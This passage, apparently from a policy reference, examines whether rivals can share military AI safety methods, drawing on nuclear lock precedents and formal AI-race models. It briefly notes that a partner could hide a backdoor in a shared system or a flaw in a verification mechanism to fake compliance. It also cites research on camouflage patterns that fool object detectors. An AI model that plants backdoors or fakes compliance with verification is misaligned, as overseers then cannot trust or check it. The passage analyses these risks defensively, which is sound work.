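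Pakistani officials have since said they developed their own locks. If so, Pakistan got much of the safety benefit without American devices, but outsiders can't judge how good the locks are.

### Russia, 1994–2007

Russia accepted far more help. Congress created the Nunn-Lugar programme in 1991 to help secure the nuclear weapons and materials of the Soviet Union, which was breaking up. The United States supplied armoured blankets to protect warheads in transit, safer railway wagons and gear for responding to accidents, among other equipment. Like the fences in Pakistan, this equipment was separate from the weapons and revealed little about them.

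Hecker first visited the Russian weapons laboratories in 1992, and American and Russian weapons scientists were soon doing joint research, including experiments that used explosives to generate very powerful electrical pulses. In December 1994 their governments agreed on what became the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which let the two countries' laboratories share unclassified technical information about keeping warheads safe and secure. The exchange lasted until 2007.

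One outcome was TOBOS, a Russian-built system for monitoring the safety and security of warheads. The two sides could discuss what such a system had to detect and how to test it without bringing American components near Russian warheads. The Russians therefore had less reason to worry about a kill switch, and the Americans didn't have to disclose the design of their own equipment.

### Concepts, know-how and trust

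Ding explains the four outcomes mainly by how complex the technology was. A donor can share a simple safety device by describing the idea, because the recipient's engineers can then build it themselves. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by working together and can't get from documents. Specialists have to pass this on in long conversations, and any of them might reveal a secret by accident. They need enough trust to talk freely and enough experience of each other to recognise where to stop, and they gain both through earlier technical cooperation. The theory therefore predicts that a donor can share simple devices even with a hostile state, but can share complex ones only after its scientists have worked with the recipient's.

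Tacit knowledge matters in less secret fields as well. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None succeeded with written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. A PAL inside a warhead is even harder to copy. It has to survive heat, shock and years of storage, and it must block every unauthorised attempt to use the weapon without ever blocking an authorised one. A manual could list these requirements, but engineers also learn how to meet them from prototypes that failed.

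In the 1970s, the United States secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons by passing on know-how without supplying designs. American law restricted what the Americans could disclose, so French scientists described what they were planning and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, a method known as negative guidance. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the arrangement in 1989.

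Negative guidance lets the donor stop at any time, and it suits a recipient that fears hidden features, because the recipient builds everything itself. But even short answers can reveal a lot. Suppose a laboratory has eight possible designs, only one of which works. It can find that design with three yes-or-no questions by asking about a group of four, then a group of two, then a single design. If each design would take a year to build and test, the answers may save the laboratory as much as seven years. The donor therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as their subjects. The Americans had less to fear from giving France a revealing answer than they would have had with a rival, because France was an ally and they were willing to help it with missiles and warheads as well as safety.

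### Other explanations

Ding's theory fits all four cases, but so do several other explanations.

| Case | Technology | Earlier technical cooperation | Outcome | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Concept of a simple lock | Little | Shared | Sharing cost almost nothing |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex locks, warhead safety | Some, mostly in basic science and nuclear materials | Withheld | Fear of spying; China had more to learn |
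| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex locks | Very little | Withheld, apart from site security | Treaty obligations; fear of a kill switch |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety and monitoring systems | Extensive | Shared | Russian weakness; Russia was a peer |

The law explains less than American officials suggested. The NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also forbids them to help non-nuclear-weapon states make such weapons. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China did so in 1964, so the ban on helping other states make weapons no more ruled out American assistance to China than to Russia, with which the United States cooperated under the same treaty. The legal argument against assistance is stronger for Pakistan, which the treaty counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, though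 it is debatable whether a lock helps anyone make a weapon. American secrecy law was a more general obstacle, but the United States found ways to work within it when it wanted to help France and Russia.

Politics is a more serious alternative to Ding's theory. It can't explain every case, since the Americans told the Soviets about PALs just after the Cuban missile crisis and refused to share them with Pakistan while the two countries were partners against al-Qaeda. But Hecker's account suggests that politics largely explains the Chinese case. American and Chinese scientists had known each other for years and wanted to discuss weapons safety, but the State Department kept the subject off the agenda, and the Cox report ended the programme. If political distrust prevented both the technical cooperation and the transfer, the lack of cooperation may not explain why the transfer didn't happen.

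The Chinese request of 1982, which came before the period Ding studied, also fits the theory poorly. According to Bellovin, half of America's PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981, so the United States had a simple device to offer and still refused. A defender of the theory could reply that China could already have built a simple lock from the public concept and must have been asking for something better, but Hecker doesn't specify which kind the Chinese wanted.

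After 1991, Russia and the United States had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Russia's weapons laboratories were short of money, and Americans feared that warheads or nuclear materials would go missing. Hecker expected to find similar turmoil in China but did not. Weakness may therefore explain why Russia let the Americans in, but it doesn't explain as well why the exchange lasted until 2007, when the Russian state was much stronger.

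Russia was also a peer of the United States in nuclear weapons experience. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests, the Soviet Union 715 and China about 45. Americans who discussed warhead safety with Russians were unlikely to reveal much that would improve Russian weapons. Hecker acknowledges that China "would clearly have more to learn". On this explanation, the risk of capability leakage led the United States to share complex technology only with Russia, the country that needed it least.

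Four cases are too few to separate these explanations, especially since Russia is the only one in which the United States shared complex technology with a former enemy. The interviews also have a weakness, because scientists who took part in such exchanges may be inclined to think that scientific contact made the difference, as may Hecker, who proposed the Chinese programme. Ding's account of why complex devices are hard to transfer is convincing, and it fits the approach of Hecker's laboratories, which deliberately began with easier subjects to build trust for harder ones. The evidence that a lack of earlier cooperation kept PALs from China is much weaker.

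### What carries over to military AI

The difference between a concept and know-how applies well to military AI. A government could announce that its autonomous weapons need a coded order before they can fire, or that it tests target recognisers against decoys, and a rival's engineers would understand the idea at once. They would find it harder to learn which decoys expose a weakness, how much camera vibration matters, or when a good test score is misleading. Testers learn these things by working on particular systems, and could hardly explain them to a rival without discussing how their own systems had failed.

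TOBOS is a more useful precedent here than the PAL. A donor could help a rival decide what its test equipment should measure and leave the rival to build it. The Pakistanis were suspicious of American locks, and a rival would be at least as suspicious of software from an adversary. Letting the rival build its own equipment would avoid some of that suspicion. Negative guidance could work similarly. The recipient would describe a test plan, and the donor would warn if it left out an important condition, such as snow or a jammed radio link.

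Brandt and Hecker describe another approach, which Stanford University used in a programme with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020. The organisers assumed that China could by then build whatever security technology it considered essential, so they concentrated on defining the threats and what a security system would have to do about them, using exercises based on scenarios such as a terrorist attack with radioactive material. This focus also let them avoid most of the sensitive technology. Hecker recalls that Chinese colleagues at first saw nuclear terrorism as a largely foreign problem and took it seriously only after several visits and workshops. American and Chinese experts could similarly work through an encounter between two autonomous patrol boats without discussing how either navy had programmed its boat.

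Long contact between laboratories has a drawback that PALs did not. In Hecker's view, the Chinese visitors cared less about what the Americans had built than about how American laboratories worked, because that knowledge stays useful much longer. China later rebuilt its weapons complex along similar lines. A rival that learned how to run a good testing organisation would likewise benefit across many generations of AI systems, including ones the donor would rather it didn't have.

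The lock itself applies less well to military AI. A PAL prevents unauthorised use, but many of the accidents that worry analysts of military AI begin after commanders have properly switched a system on. A patrol boat can mistake a coastguard ship for an attacker even if the order to sail came with the right code. A nuclear weapon can also stay locked for its whole life, so a delay of a few minutes to unlock it matters little. An autonomous missile defence has to react in seconds, so a crew that expects an attack will leave it unlocked.

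Bellovin advises computer security specialists to find "the One True Mandatory Path" and block it. In a warhead, that path is probably the circuit that carries power to the detonators. The circuit that releases an armed drone's weapons is similar, and a lock there could work much like a PAL. A program that plans attacks or breaks into networks has no such circuit. It can run on many computers, and anyone who can copy and edit it may be able to remove a lock.

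Twelve years passed between China's request at Lop Nur and Washington's approval of a laboratory programme that still left PALs out. That was slow even for nuclear weapons, whose designs stay in service for decades. By contrast, developers may update a military AI system many times a year, so scientists who spent several years getting to know each other would need to work on methods that still applied to the systems' replacements.

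## What do formal models predict if safety becomes cheaper for a rival?

Formal models of technology races predict that making safety cheaper for a rival can lower or raise the risk of disaster, depending mainly on who is ahead and how much each side minds losing. In the simplest model, helping a leading rival makes the race safer, but helping a trailing one can make it more dangerous because the leader then cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. Most of these models describe a race to a single breakthrough, so they apply much less well to systems already in service, such as patrol boats.

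The models are relevant to estimating how far sharing would change the probability of an accident, which is the hardest estimate to make in the donor's informal cost-benefit test. Their percentages come from parameters the modellers chose, so the direction of a result matters more than its size.

### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a short Oxford report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). The report models several teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's level of safety. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

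A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins. At e = 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much to the team as its own, and at e = 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wants to take as many precautions as it can without tempting the trailer to overtake. Each team's safety is the probability that its AI works. If the leader's safety is s and the trailer's enmity is e, the trailer's expected payoff from losing is (1 − e) × s. To win, the trailer would have to cut its own safety to just under s − D, which is also its expected payoff from winning. The two payoffs are equal when s = D ÷ e, so the leader chooses that level of safety, or 1 if D ÷ e is larger than 1. With a lead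 of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent.

### When safety costs one side more than the other

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that precautions slow every team equally. The extension below, which is this reference's own and not a result from their paper, lets the slowdown differ between teams. A team's score becomes c − k × s, where k is the speed the team loses per unit of safety, s. A test procedure from a donor would lower the recipient's k by saving it the time to develop its own.

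The trailer has D less capability than the leader, so to match the leader's score it can afford to give up only k_leader × s − D for the sake of safety. Dividing this by the trailer's own cost gives the safety it would have if it won, which is also its expected payoff from winning. The trailer is indifferent when

(k_leader × s − D) ÷ k_trailer = (1 − e) × s

Solving for s gives the leader's choice:

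s = D ÷ (k_leader − (1 − e) × k_trailer)

The result is again capped at 1. The leader also chooses 1 if the denominator is zero or negative, because the trailer then never wants to overtake. If both costs are 1, the formula reduces to D ÷ e, as in the original model.

Suppose a donor invents a method that cuts its cost of safety from 1 to 0.8, and whoever leads is ahead by 0.2. The table shows the risk of disaster before the invention, after it, and after the donor shares it.

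| Enmity | Who leads | Neither side has the method | Only the donor has it | Both have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Donor | 60% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.5 | Rival | 60% | 67% | 50% |
| 1 | Donor | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 | Rival | 80% | 80% | 75% |

If enmity is 0.5 and the donor leads, sharing raises the risk of disaster from 33 to 50 per cent. Before sharing, the donor chooses a safety level of 0.67. The rival could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.33, which is no better for it than losing. With the donor's method, the rival could win with a safety level of 0.42, which it would prefer to losing. The donor has to reduce its own safety to 0.5 to deter it. The rival still loses the race, so the added risk comes entirely from the donor's lower safety.

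If the rival leads, its precautions determine the risk. Sharing the method lets the rival take more precautions without falling behind, and the risk drops from 67 to 50 per cent. The table also gives a reason not to keep the method secret in this case. When only the donor has it, the donor is a greater threat to the rival's lead, and the rival cuts its precautions until the risk is higher than before the invention.

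When enmity is 1, the trailer gains nothing from losing safely, so it would abandon every precaution to win. The leader has to be fast enough to beat a trailer that takes no precautions, so the risk depends on the leader's safety cost but not the trailer's. Sharing leaves the risk at 75 per cent if the donor leads and lowers it from 80 to 75 per cent if the rival leads.

Sharing can also leave both states worse off. With enmity of 0.5 and the donor ahead, it reduces the donor's expected payoff from 0.67 to 0.5 and the rival's from 0.33 to 0.25. Both would do better if the rival refused the method and the donor could be sure it had. If the rival is ahead instead, both gain from sharing. A donor with enmity of 1 never gains, even when sharing lowers the risk, because it considers the rival's safe victory as bad as the disaster. Most governments would presumably prefer a rival's success to a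 nuclear war, so an enmity somewhat below 1 seems more realistic.

The effect of sharing also depends on the size of the donor's lead. With enmity of 0.5, a donor that is ahead by 0.4 or more can take every precaution whether it shares or not. At a lead of 0.3, sharing raises the risk from zero to 25 per cent, the largest increase for these costs. A donor might therefore prefer to keep the method and work on extending its lead, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models government support for developers, warns that subsidising the more safety-conscious competitor doesn't reliably make a race safer unless that competitor is much more safety-conscious than the others.

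For a donor that must decide before it knows who will lead, sharing and not sharing carry similar average risks. If each side is equally likely to be ahead and enmity is 0.5, the average risk is 50 per cent either way, but the two are equal only because of the figures used. Sharing would raise the average risk from 35 to 43 per cent if the method cut the cost of safety to 0.7, but would lower it from 57 to 56 per cent if the method cut the cost only to 0.9.

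All these figures hold enmity constant, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as a way to reduce it. When the donor leads and sharing raises the risk to 50 per cent, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.375 to bring the risk back to 33 per cent. Sharing a single test procedure is unlikely to improve relations between two great powers that much.

### How much of a safety gain survives competition

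In the extension, a method that both sides receive at once lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent. Other models are less encouraging because states in them can use a safety improvement to deploy something more powerful. The political scientist Robert Trager and four co-authors modelled this trade-off between safety and performance, and Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their work. In their model, a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at any given level of performance. Competing developers then accept more risk again in return for higher performance, and competition can cancel the whole safety gain.

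The safety gain remains if developers are already at the "performance boundary", where raising performance further would be prohibitively expensive. They can't trade the improvement for more performance, so they keep it as safety. This implies that a safety method does the most good when used by developers who care little about safety, because they are the ones already pushing their systems to the limit. A more cautious developer still has room to raise performance and may do so in response to a small safety improvement.

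Modeling Cooperation considers an increase in total risk "highly unlikely" in practice. Such an increase would require an improvement that works at every level of performance and one particular rule for deciding who wins. The rise from 33 to 50 per cent in the extension is compatible with this finding because the breakthrough in Trager's model reaches everyone at once, whereas the extension gives the method to a trailing competitor that lacked it, which removes an advantage the leader was using to stay safe.

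*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, finds more ways a safety improvement can backfire. In its model, two states gradually learn about a dangerous new technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

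In one example with enmity of 0.3, each deployment of the most powerful version carries a fixed chance of disaster. If that chance is above about 20 per cent, both states can hold back while one of them is behind, and deploy only the weaker version if they draw level. Below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have. A safety method that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent would make each deployment safer, but both states would stop holding back and the total risk of disaster would rise. A much larger cut would bring the total risk down again, because states already deploying their most powerful systems cannot become less cautious.

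Stafford, Trager and Dafoe give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which they say major powers had refrained from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial advance in safety might persuade governments that these weapons were safe enough to use, which could increase the total risk. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their results until these would reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful alternative safer. A safety improvement is more likely to reduce the total risk when enmity between states is higher, because they will then accept more risk to deploy powerful weapons, with or without the improvement.

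As in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, sharing with a trailer is less harmful in the extension when enmity is high, but the mechanism differs. A desperate trailer in the extension takes no precautions, so it can't use shared safety methods to become a greater threat. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, desperate states have already deployed their most dangerous weapons. Two different mechanisms lead to the same conclusion, which makes it somewhat more credible than a result from either model alone.

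The models give conflicting predictions about whether a close race is dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a smaller lead always means more risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that if enmity is high and the trailing state has a reasonable chance of winning with the technology it already has, it may gamble on deploying that technology before it is safe. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely and might hope to win without gambling. Knowledge that helps such a rival catch up could therefore reduce the risk of a shared disaster. The donor would still face a stronger competitor, which is a disadvantage under the informal test.

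### What sharing reveals about each side

Exchanging test methods or accident records also tells each side something about the other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge can itself increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give an average risk of zero if neither team knows either capability. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if each knows both. Teams that discover they are nearly level have the strongest reason to cut corners on safety.

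With less enmity, more openness about capabilities can reduce the risk. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when it knows both. A team with low capability takes large risks if it has to guess its rival's capability, but it may give up if it can see that it is far behind.

The original model assumes that the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A race is "decisive" in this model if a small advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a team's chance of winning. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was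 safer than private knowledge until the race became quite decisive. At the point where this reversed, a state with a performance lead of 0.1 (on a scale where full safety lowers performance by 1) would win about 65 per cent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. After the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of turning out missiles like sausages, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Better information would probably have slowed that race. Information had the opposite effect in October 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviets were slightly ahead and the Americans hurried to launch their own satellite. These cases are weak evidence that the model is right, because they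 were chosen to illustrate it.

Two equally useful pieces of safety advice can therefore have different effects. A general procedure for checking training data reveals little about how well the donor's target recogniser works, but a detailed record of the recogniser's failures might reveal that the two sides are nearly equal. If a small advantage could decide the competition, both sides would then have a reason to shorten their testing.

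### Models with repeated choices

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once, and there are no later rounds. Several newer models let competitors change their choices as they observe each other. Most of these models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work, and they describe companies more than armed forces.

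In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced firm's technology gets ahead of that research. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

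In this model, a safety method that both sides can use is comparable to faster safety research. Firms give up less profit through restraint because they don't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. Suppose full-speed development raises both firms' profits by about 10 per cent a year and safety research advances at half that speed. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety research do better by both keeping pace with that research than by racing if racing carries a constant disaster risk of more than 5 per cent a year. If safety research advances at four-fifths of full speed, the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

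Restraint doesn't always follow, though. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the risk is low enough, firms race even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, since a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A donor that shares test methods while concealing what its new systems can do may therefore undo part of the benefit of sharing.

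*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models players deciding whether to wait or deploy AGI. The possible catastrophe reduces every player's payoff by the same amount, so it cancels out of the decision, and they race as if the danger did not exist, however large it is. By the same logic, a method that reduced the danger equally for everyone would not encourage anyone to deploy sooner, so earlier deployment would not offset any of the safety gain. A method that only one side received would break the symmetry this result depends on.

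When safety work takes fewer resources, it also frees people and computers for other work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, depending on the size of the market. A military that saves a year of its testers' time could likewise run more tests or deploy earlier.

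A donor that deals with a rival repeatedly can also share in exchange for something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary draft, models a technology race in which the leader passes some discoveries to the trailer, and the trailer agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The paper compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. The bargain can hold without outside enforcement because the leader shares only as long as the trailer holds back, and the trailer can return to the race if the sharing stops. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the leader's advantage is neither too small nor too large.

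Stafford and Trager don't model investment in safety, and a safety method would be awkward to use in a bargain. The donor can't take back a test procedure once a rival has it, so the donor would need to keep producing something worth waiting for, such as procedures for new generations of AI. Proposals to share coded locks or accident-prevention methods usually ask for nothing in return, which makes them simpler but gives the donor no influence over what the recipient does next.

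### Condemn, strike or assist

Race models assume that both sides want the technology, but a donor may also worry that offering help will encourage a rival to acquire a weapon it might have done without. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) examines this problem for the United States and new nuclear states. It starts from a dilemma in nonproliferation policy. Denying materials and help to states that seek the bomb makes those that get it anyway more likely to have unsafe arsenals. The United States could continue to condemn such a state, hoping it would disarm, attack before it had a usable weapon, or accept the weapon and help make it safe.

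In their models, the right choice depends on whether the United States is a "purist" that opposes any spread of nuclear weapons or a "pragmatist" that will tolerate some. It also depends on the type of state the United States faces, including its size, friendliness and tolerance for risk, and on how far that state has got, from preparing to build a weapon to having a fully deployed force.

Feaver and Niou modelled a contest between the United States and a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a signalling game, in which each side's actions give clues about its intentions. North Korea wants the United States never to attack, and the United States wants North Korea never to deploy its weapons, whatever kind of government the other side has. An American offer to make the weapons safe could weaken the American position, since it suggests that Washington has stopped trying to prevent deployment.

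China's military AI is very different on all three measures. China is a large power, an attack on its AI programmes could start the war that safety sharing is meant to prevent, and condemnation is unlikely to stop a military that already uses AI. The argument that help with safety would encourage China to acquire AI weapons is therefore weak for target-recognition systems and autonomous boats. It is stronger for weapons that neither side has fielded, which is also where *Safety Not Guaranteed* predicts that a small improvement in safety could do harm.

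### Which assumptions fail for fielded systems

The assumption of a single winner fails for most military AI. Two navies may operate autonomous boats in the same waters for decades, and neither wins by launching first. The trailing side's boats can also cause an accident, so a method that makes them safer has a direct benefit that the worked extension omits. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the assumption by letting the loser's precautions affect the outcome. States then chose less safety, because each received only part of the benefit of its own precautions. With enmity of 0.9 and no state knowing any state's capability, including its own, giving both sides' precautions equal weight reduces the chosen level of safety by 45 per cent, if that level was initially below the maximum. Making safety cheaper for one side would have to outweigh this tendency to rely on the other side's precautions.

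The models also assume a single disaster that ends the competition. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give every team a payoff of zero after a disaster, which implies that it harms them all equally. A false warning that starts a nuclear war comes close to this. Most failures of fielded systems are smaller and mainly hurt the military that owns them, which gives that military its own reason to test. But Stafford and colleagues found that their main results hold even if only the deploying state suffers. They cite the American military, which kept up a rapid shift from biplanes to jets around the Second World War even though flying accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people, a loss the Americans bore themselves.

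Rivals know some of each other's capabilities from exercises, exports and combat, but they rarely know how much testing the other side does or what it costs. This makes the worked extension hard to apply, because in it sharing can raise or lower risk depending on who leads. The United States may be ahead in one kind of system and China in another, and a donor that misjudges its position could raise a risk it meant to lower.

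The assumption that rivals choose only once is just as unrealistic. Armed forces update their software, see what goes wrong and decide again how much to test. They can respond to a rival's recklessness or restraint, as in the model by Fudenberg and Koh. The warning that sharing with a trailing rival raises the risk therefore applies best to a new system that promises a large and lasting advantage to whoever gets it first, such as a cyberweapon that could disable an enemy's command network. It applies poorly to patrol boats or target recognition systems, for which all four assumptions fail at least in part.

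The assumption that precautions always slow a state down is also doubtful for weapons, because a recogniser that makes fewer mistakes works better. In the extension, a shared method that adds to the rival's capability changes the lead as well as how much precautions slow a state down. Suppose the donor leads by 0.2, enmity is 0.5, and the method adds 0.05 to the rival's capability. The lead shrinks to 0.15, and the risk of disaster after sharing is about 63 per cent instead of 50. If the rival leads by 0.2 instead, the same addition extends its lead to 0.25 and reduces the risk to about 38 per cent, but the donor has helped its rival to win.

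## Can knowledge of how to make military AI safe be separated from knowledge of how to make it powerful?

Knowledge of how to restrain a military AI system is fairly easy to separate from knowledge of how to make it powerful, but knowledge of how to make it reliable is not. For example, a lock that stops a patrol boat from firing without an order does not improve its aim, but a method that helps a target recogniser make fewer mistakes also helps it find targets. The answer also depends largely on what the donor fears losing, because sharing a method can harm it in three ways.

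### Three costs of disclosure

Capability leakage is help with safety that also makes the recipient's systems more powerful or more useful in war. Vulnerability exposure is disclosure that shows a rival how the donor's systems fail or how to defeat them. The donor may also give away intelligence about its programmes, such as what it is building and where it expects to fight. In the donor's test, all three count towards K, except that capability leakage counts towards E when it improves the system the donor meant to make safer.

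Sharing methods for the target recogniser could cause all three harms. Suppose the rival's recogniser gives each alarm a confidence score. The scores are well calibrated if alarms scored at 90 per cent are correct 90 per cent of the time. This recogniser's scores are well calibrated in the desert, but in snow its 90 per cent alarms are correct only 30 per cent of the time. The rival has ten such alarms from each region and ten missiles, and every missile hits the vehicle it aims at. If the rival believes the scores, it has no reason to prefer one alarm to another, so on average it destroys six launchers and four lorries. If a donor teaches it to correct the scores, it fires all ten missiles in the desert and on average destroys nine launchers and one lorry, which is three more launchers and three fewer lorries than before.

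The result changes if the rival has plenty of missiles. Without the corrected scores, it would have fired at all 20 vehicles, destroying 12 launchers and eight lorries. If the corrected scores lead it not to fire at the snow alarms, it destroys nine launchers and one lorry, so the donor loses three fewer launchers. The same method can therefore make a rival that is short of missiles more capable, but restrain a rival that has plenty.

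A failure report exposes the donor's vulnerabilities. If the donor explains that its own recogniser misses launchers under a certain kind of netting, the rival knows which netting to buy. Rivals can already get some help from civilian research. *VFACamou* (2026) describes computer-generated clothing patterns that made people harder for drones to detect, in tests on eight object detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) found that vehicle patterns also worked against detectors that had not been used to design them. A rival may therefore be able to hide from the donor's recogniser without a failure report, though the report would still save it from guessing which methods work. Because patterns can work against more than one detector, a report about an old recogniser might also expose its replacement.

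Some failure data reveals much less. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) cite American tests in which Maven, the military's targeting software, identified objects with 60 per cent accuracy as of 2024, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. A rival could learn from those figures that the software was less accurate than human analysts, which is useful intelligence, but not how to hide a launcher from it.

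Sharing a test plan would mainly give away intelligence about where and how the donor expects to fight. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires a set of test data that developers never see, based on existing scenarios such as those used in defence planning. The manual is public and names no scenario, but a completed plan would reveal much more. If half the test images for a drone showed one stretch of coast in the typhoon season, a rival could guess where the donor expected to fight, and the altitudes in the plan would suggest how high the drones would fly. The donor can't easily make the plan less specific, because the test would then be a poorer match for the mission. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), which works through the purchase of an imaginary targeting system, points to supplementary American guidance under which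 testers should describe the operating conditions.

A careful editor can remove place names and descriptions of the donor's weaknesses from a document. Editing does much less to prevent capability leakage, because the donor set out to share the useful method itself.

### Four areas of safety research

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall and colleagues sort AI safety research by how risky it would be for rivals to work on it together. They consider AI in general, with no special attention to weapons, and look for four risks:

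- Cooperation might advance the most capable AI systems everywhere.
- It might help a rival catch up.
- It might reveal other national secrets. A study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure, for example, may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.
- It might give a partner an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in a system that both sides use.

Sharing safety methods can leak capabilities, either by advancing AI everywhere or by helping a rival catch up. It can also reveal secrets, including vulnerabilities and intelligence about programmes. Sabotage is a separate danger, and it falls mainly on the recipient when a donor hands over a finished tool.

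Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to four areas of research, starting with verification mechanisms, which are technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it. They rate this area as relatively safe because checking a claim usually adds nothing to the system. The parties can also agree beforehand on what the check will reveal, as in the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But mathematical checks can uncover properties that the developers did not know about, checks built into chips may require detailed knowledge of the hardware, and an inspector in a data centre may notice how its security works. A partner might also build a flaw into the mechanism so that it can fake compliance. Developing the mechanism in the open, with rewards for anyone who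 finds a flaw, would make that harder.

Shared protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident and rules for reporting one. They are also suitable for cooperation between rivals, because they record what all the parties already know and don't require access to anyone's AI. The main danger is political, since states and companies try to write standards that favour themselves.

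Sharing infrastructure, meaning computers and software for safety research, is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and a partner might tamper with the cluster. But general software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, probably reveals little sensitive information.

Evaluation methods can help developers make a system more powerful, although measuring an ability doesn't directly improve it. Evaluators try to get the best possible performance out of a system, and developers can adopt their techniques. For example, telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that instruction built in. Developers can also use a score for a dangerous ability as a target. Joint testing may require access to the models themselves.

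Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification mechanisms and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the other two. They base this ranking on reasoning about each area, not on measurements of how much information leaked through past cooperation. They also leave the benefits of cooperation for later research, so a donor can't tell from the ranking which area would prevent the most accidents.

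### What changes for weapons

The lack of benefits matters most for verification, which reveals little sensitive knowledge partly because it does little to improve a system. Proof that a rival trained its recogniser on a particular dataset doesn't make the recogniser mistake fewer lorries for launchers. Verification is more useful for arms control, where one side wants to check the other's promise. The Open Skies approach is also harder to apply to a weapon, because the two sides start with so little shared knowledge of it.

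Evaluations are much more sensitive for military AI than for civilian AI. A company may test whether its chatbot can help with cyberattacks so that it can suppress that ability. But a military wants its cyberweapon to have the ability, and RAND warns that developers could use such an evaluation to train it into a system. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could limit themselves to harmless subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased content. For a target recogniser, even testing for false outputs is sensitive, because those errors mean missed launchers and wasted missiles.

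Infrastructure has the same problem. A simulator realistic enough to test a recogniser in snow can also produce snowy images for training it.

Protocols are the safest methods to share. A rival learns nothing about the sharing state's weapons from a rule that testers must keep some data hidden from developers, or from a blank form for reporting that a drone has crossed a border. The risk rises as the two sides move from sharing principles to sharing completed forms and test data. But even a blank protocol may make a badly organised military somewhat more capable if it teaches that military to test well.

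### Techniques that resist separation

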